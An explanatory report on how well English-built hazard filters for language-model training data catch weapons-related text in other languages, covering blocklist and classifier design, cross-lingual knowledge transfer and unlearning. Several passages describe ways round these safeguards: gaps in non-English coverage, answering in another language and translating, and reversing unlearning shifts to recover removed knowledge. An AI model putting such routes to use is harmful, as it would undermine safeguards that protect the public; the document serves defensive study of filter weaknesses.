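# How well hazard filters built from English work on text in other languages

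## What is a hazard filter, and which of its parts are built from English?

A hazard filter finds and removes documents about dangerous subjects before a developer trains a language model on them. The subjects are usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models pick up most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, when a model is trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Much of that collection comes from the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reported that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, held around 250 billion pages at the time. That is too much for people to read, so developers filter with automatic tools: a blocklist (a list of terms that flag any document containing them), a classifier (a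 model trained on labelled examples to score each document), or a larger language model that judges documents against written instructions.

Developers have built and tested most of these tools on English. How much that matters depends partly on which parts of a filter rely on English. The best-documented example is the filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They released their code and models and published their prompts, minus the sensitive passages. At the time, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how, how much, or how they judged the result. (Anthropic has also published a filtering study, which is discussed later with the developers' own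 reports.) The evidence in this section therefore comes directly from a real hazard filter, but it covers only biology and almost only English text.

### Why filter before training

Developers can also try to keep a model from helping with weapons by training it to refuse, or by unlearning, which changes a finished model so that it no longer shows some piece of knowledge. Both tend to leave the knowledge recoverable. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. This is a serious weakness for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and alter, because the developer cannot take the copies back.

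Filtering is meant to support a stronger claim: the model never learned the material, so an attacker has nothing to recover. The team's filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on biology papers, and the team suggests that results like this could support a formal safety argument based on inability. However, filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, and filtering seems to do little against bad dispositions, such as a readiness to produce toxic text, which don't require precise knowledge.

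The claim that the model never learned something applies to its training text in every language. If a hazardous Korean document gets past the filter, the model trains on it as it does on any other document.

### One filter, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues targeted proxy knowledge rather than actual weapons instructions. Proxy knowledge is harmless but close to dangerous knowledge, so researchers can use it to test a filter safely. The proxy knowledge came from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its biology part supplies the seed documents, the example texts used to make a blocklist or a classifier's training set. These are a "Forget" set of 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge and a "Retain" set of 66,360 papers on general biology, both from PubMed, the database of medical literature. The biology part also supplies the exam,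 which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

The blocklist came first. The team prompted Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to go through the Forget papers one at a time and extract scientific terms that would be rare in general text. A second prompt asked the same model whether each term, standing alone, had to do with biological risk. A frequency check then threw out words common to all biology: a term stayed only if proxy papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences. That left 6,178 terms. (The main text says that the terms came from all 24,453 papers. The appendix says 15,231, the papers in the training split, which makes more sense, as the team had to hold some back for testing.)

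Next, a program looked up every listed term in every training document. This is plain string matching, fast enough to run on ordinary processors. Documents with two or more listed terms went on to the next stage. All other documents, including 91.58% of the pretraining documents, stayed in the training data without further review.

The second stage is a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, an encoder that turns texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and places texts with similar meanings near each other. For example, "The vaccine worked" and "the jab was effective" should be close together although they share only one word. The team trained the encoder further on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them proxy documents, to give any text a score between 0 and 1 for containing proxy knowledge. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and if any chunk scores above a set threshold,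 the filter removes the whole document. In the team's illustration, a sentence about Albert Camus doesn't trip the blocklist, so it isn't sent to the classifier. Advice to cover one's cough is sent there because it mentions pathogens, and the classifier lets it through.

The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the 409,935,485 pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. The "weak" filter used the same blocklist for pretraining and added the classifier only for annealing, a short final stage of training on 50 billion tokens (word pieces) with a larger share of scientific text. In that stage, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 4.96%.

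So the classifier can clear documents that the blocklist flagged, but it cannot flag ones that the blocklist missed. In English this is a sensible way to save computing, and even the most compute-intensive version of the pipeline used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model. In another language, it means that the filter can catch only what the blocklist recognizes.

### Scoring a filter

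Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags. If it flags 98 out of 100, its recall is 98%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags. If it flags 5 of every 100 cookery pages, its false-positive rate on those pages is 5%.

On held-out WMDP papers and machine-written variants of them, the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues reached a recall of 98.02%. They don't report its false-positive rate, but their other figures imply that it was about 54%. These are a precision of 58.28% (the share of flagged documents that were proxy documents) and an accuracy of 68.75%. If *p* is the proportion of proxy documents in the test, correct flags make up 0.9802*p* of the test, wrong flags 0.9802*p* × (0.4172 / 0.5828), or about 0.70*p*, and misses about 0.02*p*. Wrong flags and misses must add up to 31.25% of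 the test, so *p* is about 0.43 and the false-positive rate about 54%. The harmless papers in this test are mostly biology papers, which are the hardest case for the blocklist. On the web at large, it flagged only 8.42% of documents.

For a two-stage filter the recalls multiply:

recall of the pipeline = recall of the blocklist × share of escalated hazardous documents that the classifier flags

The second factor cannot exceed one, so the pipeline's recall cannot exceed the blocklist's. Suppose an English blocklist finds two terms in only 30 of 100 hazardous documents in Thai (the numbers are invented). The pipeline then catches at most 30, even with a perfect classifier behind the blocklist. The coverage gap is a filter's recall on hazardous text in English minus its recall on such text in another language. Here it would be 98 − 30 = 68 percentage points.

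Nobody measured the filter's recall on the real training data, even in English, and the team give the cost of labelling that many documents as the reason. They reason instead that the filter must have caught enough because the filtered model does badly on an exam. On 868 questions that resist guessing from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 42.97% and the strongly filtered one 35.37%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36.34% and the filtered one 24.44%, which is chance level. The average on four general tests barely differed between them (56.05% unfiltered, 55.53% filtered).

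This is reasonable up to a point, but the Forget set includes papers that WMDP's makers used to write the exam questions, so the seeds and the exam share a source. The result is good evidence that the filter removes text resembling its seeds, but weaker evidence about hazardous text that looks different, especially text in another script.

### Where the English sits

English enters this pipeline at eight points.

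| Part of the filter | What O'Brien and colleagues used | Where English comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition | Instructions to Llama 3.3 70B on what counts as proxy knowledge | The instructions are in English |
| Seed documents | PubMed papers from WMDP | English papers |
| Terms | 6,178 terms from those papers | English spellings and phrases, alongside gene symbols and Latin names |
| Labels | WMDP's own sorting, plus Llama's verdicts on about 75,000 web documents | Every labelled training document is English |
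| Encoder | ModernBERT-Large | Further training on English text only |
| Threshold | 0.0105 | Set by the share it removed from a largely English mix |
| Test set | Held-out WMDP papers and the WMDP exam | Both in English |
| Corpus | DCLM, a public collection of web text | English by design |

Some of these entries rest on explicit statements. O'Brien and colleagues call DCLM "an English-language web corpus" and write that the weak filter "was only trained on English text". The second statement shows that the labelled documents, and therefore the seeds, were in English. It doesn't show which languages were in ModernBERT's pretraining data. This matters in practice because an encoder has something to carry over into Spanish only if it has had some earlier exposure to the language.

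The terms are the part of the filter most strictly tied to English. The extraction prompt tells Llama to leave out "common English words", which explicitly assumes that the text is in English. A Russian word never occurs in the English papers used for the frequency check, so it cannot get onto the list, however closely it relates to the subject.

When building the labelled training set, the team worried that a classifier trained almost entirely on scientific papers would struggle with other kinds of writing. They therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, added documents from other fields such as law and physics as harmless examples, and mixed in the 75,000 web documents. These changes widen the range of genres or subjects but don't add any languages. The same worry applies to other languages at least as strongly, and the same kind of remedy is available,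 since a model that can turn a paper into a lecture can also translate it.

The right threshold depends on how scores are distributed across a particular body of text. The team chose a cut-off of 0.0105, which is very low on a scale from 0 to 1, because it removed about 5% of the annealing documents. Raising it to 0.5 reduced that share to 2.02%. If Hindi documents tend to score higher or lower than English ones, the same 0.0105 will remove far too much Hindi or far too little, and no one could tell which from the English figures.

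The DCLM corpus is English because its developers chose English. Developers usually select English text with language identification tools, which automatically guess a document's language. Given "Wo ist der Bahnhof?", the tool should identify German with high confidence. Albalak and colleagues describe how much depends on the confidence a developer requires. The developers of C4, an early English web corpus, kept only pages that their tool rated English with a probability of at least 0.99. Dolma's developers later used a threshold of 0.5 and still discarded 61.7% of web pages. A lower threshold keeps more data but lets in more foreign text, while a higher one discards English dialects along with the foreign text. Because these tools make errors, an "English" corpus still contains some foreign text, which the hazard filter has to handle.

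Language identification will matter more to anyone who wants a separate hazard filter for each language, since every document must first be sent to the right filter. A widely used identifier, fastText, covers 176 of the world's several thousand languages. Broader tools exist, but Albalak and colleagues note that they have poor precision on the languages with the least data, and documents that switch language partway through can make the classifiers fail altogether. These problems mostly affect low-resource languages such as Uyghur, which have little digital text and few labelled examples or tools. For such languages, selecting web addresses known to carry the language can work better than any classifier.

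In their review of earlier work, O'Brien and colleagues mention the "massively multilingual nature of internet text" as one of the things that make web data hard to curate. They don't discuss language in their limitations section, which covers the size of the models, the narrowness of the exam, the difficulty of defining harm, and the weaknesses of filtering itself. The version of *Deep Ignorance* published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), shortens the limitations discussion to a paragraph and also leaves out language. The omission is defensible in a study of English models trained on English text, and becomes a problem only if somebody applies the 98% figure to a multilingual model.

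A filter tested only on an English corpus has not been shown to fail in other languages. The blocklist's dependence on English spelling is a strong reason to expect problems, but only testing can show how large they are. For the classifier, even the direction of the effect is unknown.

The team reports one example of the classifier handling another language. The annealing mix included Flan, a collection of practice tasks, many of them translation exercises. Among the documents that the weak filter removed, the team found a set of English-to-French exercises, including one about drought monitoring, and considered it an obvious false positive. They suggest that the translation tasks may have caused the error, since the classifier was trained only on English. This is a single document, and it must have matched the blocklist first, so it is weak evidence. But here the filter removed harmless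 French, whereas the usual worry is that it will let dangerous French through.

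## How much does hazardous text in other languages matter?

A filter could miss most of the hazardous text in a language without causing much harm if there is very little of that text or if the model learns nothing usable from it. To judge whether a coverage gap matters, a developer therefore also needs to know how much hazardous text the training data contains in other languages, and whether a model trained on hazardous text in Turkish, for example, can use it to answer questions in English.

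The evidence on how much hazardous text exists in other languages comes from a search of real training data. The evidence on whether knowledge transfers between languages is less direct. Researchers have taught models harmless or invented facts in one language, asked for them in another, and then usually tried to make the models unlearn them. None of these studies tested a hazard filter.

### Counting chemical names

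Apertus is a Swiss family of language models with public training data. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an index of 8.6 trillion of Apertus's 15.2 trillion training tokens. Searching the index for a word returns the documents that contain it. English web text makes up about 4.8 trillion of the indexed tokens and multilingual web text about 3.6 trillion. Most of the rest is code.

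The team searched this index for 17 chemical terms from a published book on chemical warfare agents and found 2.96 million hits in English. The seven other languages they tried had 1.53 million hits in total (a sum not given in the paper), or about a third of all hits: 0.58 million in German, 0.23 million in Italian, 0.22 million each in Spanish and Portuguese, 0.12 million each in French and Dutch, and 0.04 million in Serbo-Croatian.

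This is direct evidence about training data, but a hit is only weak evidence that a document is hazardous. The highest counts are for common chemicals such as glycerine and nitric acid, and the team say that most mentions of these would be unrelated to making weapons. They also report "substantial counts" outside English of rare terms that they consider unequivocally connected to weapons synthesis. This result is more worrying, and they conclude from it that developers have to curate their data in many languages. Still, a treaty, a customs list or a history of the First World War would also contain such names.

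The total may also be too high, because some spellings are the same in several languages. The search program ignores accents and capitalization when comparing words, and the paper doesn't explain how the team assigned hits to languages. Glycerine is "glicerina" in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, so the team could have counted one page three times. The totals for these three languages are suspiciously close. If they count the same pages, the non-English total falls from 1.53 million to about 1.09 million.

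However, another feature of the index may make the European counts too low. Some of the European text came from a collection that deliberately repeats its best documents, with up to eight copies of each. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues removed the repeats, about 68% of the documents, before indexing that part. A model trained on the full collection would therefore see each indexed document about three times on average. The repeats matter because, the researchers argue, what a model memorizes depends on how often a piece of information occurs, not on its share of the data.

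The seven languages all have plenty of digital text. The team searched for profanity in Thai, Kabyle and a few other languages, but not for chemicals, so these counts don't show how much hazardous text exists in low-resource languages. There is probably much less of it, because those languages have less text of every kind.

An English-only corpus contains other languages only by mistake, but even a low error rate in language identification lets through many documents when the corpus has hundreds of millions. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the roughly 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus was in another language (the rate is invented). That would be 410,000 documents. If they covered the same subjects as the English ones, a blocklist in the right languages would flag 8.42% of them, or about 34,500. The English blocklist would catch only those that contained gene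 symbols, Latin names or English terms.

A model probably could not do much with this leftover text. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, which they class as English-only models, on invented facts in Spanish. They concluded that the models, which had little ability in Spanish, had overfitted to the text, memorizing the examples without learning much that generalized. The same amount of stray foreign text is therefore less of a worry in an English model than in a multilingual one.

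### Learning in one language, answering in another

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, came closest to simulating a filter that works only in English. They started from 100 real news stories and added a false detail to each. In a story about an art exhibition, for example, they added a claim that some of the artworks contained subliminal messages. GPT-4o then wrote 100 true articles and 20 false ones for every story. The true articles stayed in English, while the false ones were machine-translated into German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian.

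The researchers fine-tuned nine copies of Llama 3 8B, each on the true English articles plus the false articles in a single language. They kept the true text in English to mimic a developer who has cleaned the English data but missed the other languages. They assumed that filters fail this way and didn't measure it. After fine-tuning, they asked each model 100 questions about the false details in all nine languages.

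When the question was in the same language as the false articles, at least 60 of the 100 answers repeated the falsehood. When the languages differed, the number often exceeded 40 if both were high-resource and was typically above 20 if at least one was low-resource. A model trained on the true articles alone produced almost no false answers, so the falsehoods came from the planted false articles.

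The paper gives contradictory results for Hausa. It reports that false articles in any language led to at least 20 false answers to English questions, but also that the Hausa model gave 82 false answers in Hausa and at most 11 in any other language, including English. If the second claim is right, Hausa text mostly affected answers in Hausa.

A much larger experiment shows more clearly how uneven the transfer is. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them low-resource. They relied mainly on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, so no model could have known the answers beforehand. They fine-tuned three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) on it in 27 languages, one language at a time.

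The measure is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. After a model learned facts in one language, such as Turkish, this probability rose by 0.82 on average when the question and answer were both in that language. It rose by 0.47 when only the question was in a different language, such as Thai, and by 0.09 when neither was in the training language.

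The last figure understates transfer because it averages over many languages that the models can hardly read or write. On Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, Llama 3.2 3B scored 83.6% in English and 25.2% in Somali, which is no better than guessing. When both question and answer changed language, Llama's average gain was 0.03, compared with 0.14 for Tiny Aya, a model built for many languages. Tiny Aya gained about 0.30 in Danish and Vietnamese.

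For a hazard filter, transfer into English probably matters most. English questions worked best in all three models. When the question was in English and the answer was in the training language, the gain was between 0.64 and 0.66. When the answer was also in English, the gain was 0.25 for Qwen and 0.22 for Llama. An attacker who cannot get a good answer in English could therefore ask for one in the training language and use a translation program.

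The languages that passed on the most knowledge were mostly large ones, with Spanish first in every model. But Hausa and Zulu were among Tiny Aya's ten best sources, at 0.148 and 0.144, compared with 0.166 for Spanish. Neither made the top ten for the other two models. So if a filter misses hazardous text in Zulu, whether the knowledge spreads to other languages seems to depend on how well the model knows Zulu, which developers are working to improve.

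Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found the same pattern when they measured answers instead of probabilities. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the TOFU facts in five languages, one at a time, and a second model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. After learning the facts in English, the model scored 93 out of 100 in English but only 10 to 15 in the other four languages. The table shows the opposite direction, which matters for a leak: facts learned in the other languages and tested in English. The last two columns add the paper's reported changes to the original scores.

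| Language of training | Question and answer in that language | Question and answer in English | English question, answer in that language | Question and answer in that language, after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82 | 8 | 19 | 82 |
| German | 90 | 16 | 49 | 49 |
| Russian | 95 | 12 | 32 | 85 |
| Turkish | 99 | 11 | 44 | 44 |

The Turkish model scores 11 when tested in English, but telling it to answer in Turkish raises the score to 44 without further training. Much of the difficulty is therefore in putting the answer into another language rather than finding it. Someone who tested the model only in English could wrongly conclude that no knowledge had transferred.

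To look for an explanation, Xiang and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors for the same question in two languages. The vectors stayed similar through most of the layers and diverged only in the last ones, where the model prepares the words of its answer. Much of that divergence disappeared when they told the model to answer in the training language. They note that similar vectors don't prove that the model is using the same fact. But together with the scores, these findings make a low English result poor evidence that a model has learned nothing from foreign-language text.

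### Can unlearning clean up afterwards?

A developer who suspects a leak could try to remove the knowledge from the finished model, probably working and testing in English. Lu and Koehn tried this on their nine models. When the false articles had been in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. When the articles had been in another language, unlearning in English removed 90% of the false answers to English questions, but only 55% of those to questions in the articles' language. Testing only in English would have missed that nearly half of the false answers in the articles' language remained.

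Unlearning in the language of the false articles had the opposite weakness. It removed 97% of the false answers in that language but increased those in English by 11%. Using 20 unrelated languages increased false answers by 30% in English and by 117% in low-resource languages. Only a mix of English and the language of the false articles removed nearly all the false answers. That remedy is awkward for hazardous text that a filter has missed, because the developer would have to know which language the undetected text was in.

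As the last column of the table above shows, unlearning in English roughly halved the scores for facts learned in German and Turkish, lowered Russian scores by 10 points, and had no measurable effect on Chinese scores. Xiang and colleagues attribute these differences to both script and language family. Turkish shares an alphabet with English even though the languages are unrelated, and Russian is distantly related to English but uses a different alphabet.

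Skow and colleagues compared three unlearning methods. Two of them, SimNPO and GradDiff, train the model to give the unwanted answers a lower probability. The third, RMU, disrupts the model's internal representation of the unwanted material. To make the comparison fair, the team stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of the knowledge in the training language, then tested the other languages. Removal of 100% means the model performs at the level of a comparison model that never saw the facts.

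| Result | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, question and answer in the language of training | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed, only the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed, both in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

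GradDiff seems to do best, but a figure above 100% means that the model became worse than one that had never learned the facts, which indicates damage rather than clean removal. RMU removed the least, even though it is the method closest in purpose to a hazard filter, since Li and colleagues introduced it together with WMDP, the benchmark for hazardous knowledge.

These percentages make the problem look larger than it is in some languages, because they are shares of what the model had gained in each language, and that gain was often small. Half of a gain of 0.1, for example, is only 0.05. But some widely spoken languages were also among the worst. After RMU, Russian was the worst language for 27 of the 70 models analysed, and English for 10.

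In another test, the team taught the models facts in six languages at once and then graded complete answers. After unlearning in English alone, 55% of the models' answers across the six languages still contained the whole fact. Unlearning in all six cut this to 14%, but 17% of the answers were then gibberish, compared with 3% before.

Unlearning a fact in one script can leave it almost intact in another script of the same language. In one study, researchers trained a model to unlearn facts using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. For one question, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

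In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.1, in ten languages, about real events that happened after its release, such as the hurricanes of 2024. They then applied six unlearning methods in one language at a time. The model always recalled more in the other languages than in the one used for unlearning, so they conclude that forgetting carries over only partly from one language to another.

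The results seem milder when compared with their model that never saw the events. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, that model scored 0.21 and the original model scored 0.77. After unlearning, the average in the other languages was 0.16 or lower for all six methods, below even the model that never saw the events, partly because unlearning had also damaged related knowledge. But there were some large failures within those averages. With GradDiff, which they call GD, unlearning in Bengali left an English score of 0.519, while unlearning in English left a Bengali score of 0.009.

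Shao and colleagues also found that forcing the model to answer in a different language from the question recovered less knowledge. This is compatible with the Turkish result above, though it looks like the reverse. Their model had learned every fact in all ten languages, so it could draw on what it had learned in the question's language, and switching languages only added a translation step.

Lizzo and Heck report that most unlearning methods fail outside the language used for unlearning, and that forgetting carries over better from English to other languages than the reverse. But most of the methods they tried failed their test even when both the unlearning and the testing were in English, so the failures in other languages are weak evidence that language was the cause. The exception was a method that finds and removes the directions in the model's weights associated with a piece of knowledge.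 Its effects carried over to other languages much better, but Lizzo and Heck developed it themselves, and others have not yet tested it as widely.

Unlearning may not remove the knowledge. Xiang and colleagues made a model unlearn facts about a separate set of authors, recorded how its internal vectors shifted, and reversed that shift in the model they wanted to attack. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, without any retraining. They measured the shift using only English questions, but reversing it also recovered some answers in the other languages. They tuned the strength of the reversal on the same facts they were trying to recover, so these results are upper limits. Still, the results fit the findings of O'Brien and colleagues on how easily attackers undo such safeguards, and they make unlearning a poor substitute for filtering out the text in the first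 place.

### Would a small leak teach a model anything?

All of these experiments trained models on facts in a far more concentrated form than a leaky filter would let through. A hazardous page in a pretraining corpus is one among billions. In Lu and Koehn's study, one article in six was false, and each falsehood appeared in 20 articles. Skow and colleagues trained their models on the invented facts five or six times.

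The facts are also simple. Recalling an invented author's birthplace takes one step, while making a weapon would take many, along with practical skills that no quiz about authors measures. The probability a model assigns to a correct answer is an even less direct measure of what it can do, because that probability can rise without the model ever giving the answer.

The best evidence that small amounts of hazardous text have little effect comes from a real hazard filter. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Models protected by other methods resisted for less than a tenth as long. If it is hard to restore the knowledge with 300 million tokens of concentrated material, a few stray documents should hardly matter.

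The Apertus counts give a rough sense of scale. If pages average 1,000 tokens and one in 100 of the 1.53 million hits outside English is truly hazardous (the page length and the hazardous share are both invented), the leak would be about 15 million tokens, a twentieth of the 300 million that the filtered models withstood. If one in five were hazardous, the leak would be about 300 million tokens.

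This argument is persuasive for stray foreign-language documents in an English corpus. It is weaker for a multilingual model, because a leak during pretraining differs from an attack on a finished model in several ways. The following points are based on reasoning rather than experiments.

The models that withstood the attack had learned very little of the material in any language, so the result doesn't cover a multilingual model with an English filter, which may already have learned some of it in Russian. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning can quickly revive abilities that a model has but doesn't show. Knowledge that a model can express in Russian but not in English could be such an ability. An attacker might then need only to fine-tune the model on harmless translations from Russian, without any hazardous text.

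If the filter barely works in Russian, the model trains on the hazardous Russian documents and also on all the Russian textbooks and papers that explain them. The attacked models had gaps in the background knowledge that would have helped them understand the new material, because the strong English filter had removed more than 8% of documents, including plenty of ordinary biology.

When and how often a model sees hazardous text also matters, but the direction of the effect is unclear. In pretraining, copies of a document can appear at widely separated points, which may help the model retain it, but training on trillions of other tokens may overwrite it. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues cite work in which language models memorized text from a single example, so a model may still learn hazardous text that is rare. The filtered models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and larger models generally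 memorize more from the same text.

The risk is therefore greatest for languages that make up a large part of the training data and that the model knows well, such as Russian, Chinese or Spanish. A filter could miss enough hazardous text in these languages to matter, and the model could learn from it. The risk is probably smaller for a language like Kabyle, because there is less text and the model knows the language less well, though this could change as models improve.

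A direct test would train two models from scratch on the same English and Russian text, filtering hazardous material from the English for both models but from the Russian for only one. Researchers could then compare the models on proxy questions in both languages, including English questions with Russian answers, and repeat the comparison after briefly training both on harmless translation. The test would mainly require a Russian filter good enough to serve as the standard and enough computing for two training runs.

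## What does an English keyword list catch in another language, and does translating it help?

The pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues sends a Russian document to the classifier only if it contains at least two of 6,178 terms that came from English papers. Whether a document gets through depends on how many of those terms Russian authors write exactly as they appear in English.

Nobody seems to have published a test of an English keyword blocklist on hazardous text in other languages. This section therefore relies on simple arithmetic and on tests of lists of swear words and insults, which researchers have translated into as many as 200 languages.

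### Which terms survive

String matching compares characters, not meanings. A program searching for "wolf" reports every place where those four letters appear consecutively in that order. Most programs convert the text to lower case first, and many accept a match only if it has a space or punctuation mark on each side, because otherwise "cat" would match "education".

Some terms look the same in almost any language. A biologist writing in Polish or Korean will usually give the name *Canis lupus* in Latin letters at least once, and the formula for table salt is NaCl in a Chinese paper too. Gene symbols and catalogue numbers also tend to stay the same. Cognates (related words in different languages) are sometimes spelled identically, as "hospital" is in English, Spanish and Portuguese. But a single extra letter prevents a whole-word match, so "vitamin" matches in German but misses French "vitamine"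 and Spanish "vitamina". Abbreviations can also change between languages. DNA is ADN in French and ДНК in Russian. Even a formula can fail to match, because H₂O with a true subscript is a different string from H2O.

An English biology list probably works best on research papers in other languages, because they contain many Latin names and symbols. It should do worse on manuals, forum posts and news stories, which use everyday words such as "lobo" or "волк" for a wolf.

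Translating the list solves the problem of vocabulary but runs into the grammar and spelling of each language.

| Difficulty | Harmless example | Result of a plain search |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Finnish "talo" (house) becomes "talossa" (in the house) | A whole-word search for "talo" misses it |
| Changing stems | Finnish "käsi" (hand) becomes "käden" (of the hand) | Searching for the start of the word fails too |
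| Compounds | German "Bratapfel" (baked apple) contains "Apfel" | A whole-word search for "Apfel" misses it |
| Variant transliterations | Tchaikovsky is "Tschaikowski" in German and "Čajkovskij" in Czech | Each spelling needs its own entry |
| No spaces between words | Thai "ตากลม" means "round eyes" or "exposed to the wind", depending on where one divides it | A whole-word search finds no word to compare |

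Dropping the whole-word requirement lets a filter find keywords inside compounds and in text without spaces, but it also creates false matches. In German, a search for "apfel" ("apple") also finds "Zankapfel" ("bone of contention"). In Chinese, a search for 研究生 ("graduate student") also finds 研究生命 ("to study life").

### The two-term rule

O'Brien and colleagues required two terms, which makes the blocklist much more sensitive to lost vocabulary than a one-term rule would be. Suppose that an English document contains six listed terms and that each has the same probability *p* of surviving in a Spanish version. The Spanish version escapes if no term survives or if exactly one does, so

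probability of a flag = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶ − 6*p*(1 − *p*)⁵

The table compares this with a rule that needs only one term, and with a longer document that starts with twenty terms.

| Chance that a term survives | Six terms, two needed | Six terms, one needed | Twenty terms, two needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 74% | 93% |
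| 0.1 | 11% | 47% | 61% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 26% | 26% |

Losing half of the terms costs little, but losing most of them is ruinous, especially in short documents. (One sentence in the paper implies that a document needed more than two terms. If the rule required three, the 34% would fall to 10%.)

The formula assumes that each term survives independently of the others, which is not very realistic. An author who writes one species name in Latin probably does so throughout. In the extreme case, a fifth of documents keep all six terms and the rest keep none. The average chance of survival is still 0.2, but the rule flags 20% of documents instead of 34%. If the average chance is 0.05, the same extreme raises the share of documents flagged from 3% to 5%.

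The formula also gives every term the same chance of surviving. A document might contain two gene symbols that each survive 95% of the time and four ordinary words that never do. The rule would flag it 90% of the time (0.95²), but the formula gives only 62% because it uses the average chance of survival, 0.32. In practice, whether a document is flagged depends mostly on whether it contains at least two terms that don't vary with language.

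The recall of the whole pipeline also cannot exceed these percentages. If the blocklist catches 34% of hazardous documents and the classifier flags 90% of those, the pipeline catches 31%. A perfect classifier would add only three points, while raising the survival chance from 0.2 to 0.5 would bring the pipeline's recall to 80%. A developer could easily overlook this, because testing the classifier on the documents that reach it would still show 90% recall.

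### When a foreign word is on the list

Developers who want a blocklist for many languages often start with a public one. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched the Apertus training data with LDNOOBW, a collection of obscene words in 28 languages that the developers of C4 used to clean their corpus. It has 403 terms in English, 168 in Italian, 91 in French, 66 in German, 31 in Thai, 22 in Kabyle and 14 in Filipino. A second collection, Weaponized Words, had 592 terms in English but 44 in French and 21 in Italian. Differences this large probably have more to do with the effort put into each list than with the vocabulary of each language.

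A longer list doesn't always give a more informative count. The French LDNOOBW list produced 202.5 million hits, compared with 14.9 million for German and 18.5 million for Italian. Three terms, "con", "péter" and "bitte", accounted for 189.6 million (94%) of the French hits. All three are vulgar in French, but "con" is also the Spanish and Italian word for "with", and "bitte" is German for "please". Because the search ignores accents and capitals, "péter" also matches the name Peter. Most of the French list's hits may therefore be ordinary words in other languages.

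That inference holds only if the team ran the French list on text in other languages, which is as unclear here as it was for the chemical names. Their table of indexing times pools the European languages, which suggests that a search covered them together. The Esperanto results also suggest that the team ran lists on text in other languages. The 37 Esperanto terms produced 3.1 million hits, while 38 Arabic terms produced 1.7 million, although the web holds far more Arabic than Esperanto. Without its accent, one of the three most frequent Esperanto terms becomes "pico", an everyday Spanish word for a beak or a mountain peak.

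An earlier report from the same group, *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025), instead indexed French, German, Italian and Swiss German separately. If the group had kept separate indexes, "bitte" in a German document would not have counted as French.

The earlier pipeline shows how English assumptions can affect the search program as well as the keyword list. It removed accents and then English stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". If it applied those steps to French in the order given, "thé" (tea) would have become "the" and disappeared from the index, so a search for "thé" would have found nothing.

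A false match like this only distorts the counts in an audit, but it would cause a filter that deletes any document containing a listed word to remove most of the Spanish text in the corpus.

### How well do translated lists work?

The most thorough attempt at translated lists comes from *No Language Left Behind* (NLLB Team, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), a Meta project on machine translation. The team wanted to detect when its system added insults that weren't in the original. Professional translators worked from an English list that gave each term's part of speech, register and dictionary sense. They could add inflected forms, replace an ambiguous word with a short phrase, and suggest about forty local terms with no English equivalent. A second translator could then review the result. The median list has 143 entries, but the Czech one has 2,534 and the Polish one 2,004, mostly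 because those languages have so many word endings.

To test the lists, the team used its own system to translate short English comments that people had already labelled as toxic or harmless. A comment was flagged if it contained one listed item or, under a stricter rule, two different ones. The last column averages the results for languages the system translated into reasonably well.

| Measure | English | French | Average of other languages |
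|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one item needed | 71.4% | 63.6% | 22.8% |
| Recall, two items needed | 19.7% | 14.2% | 3.2% |
| False-positive rate, one item needed | 6.6% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| False-positive rate, two items needed | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

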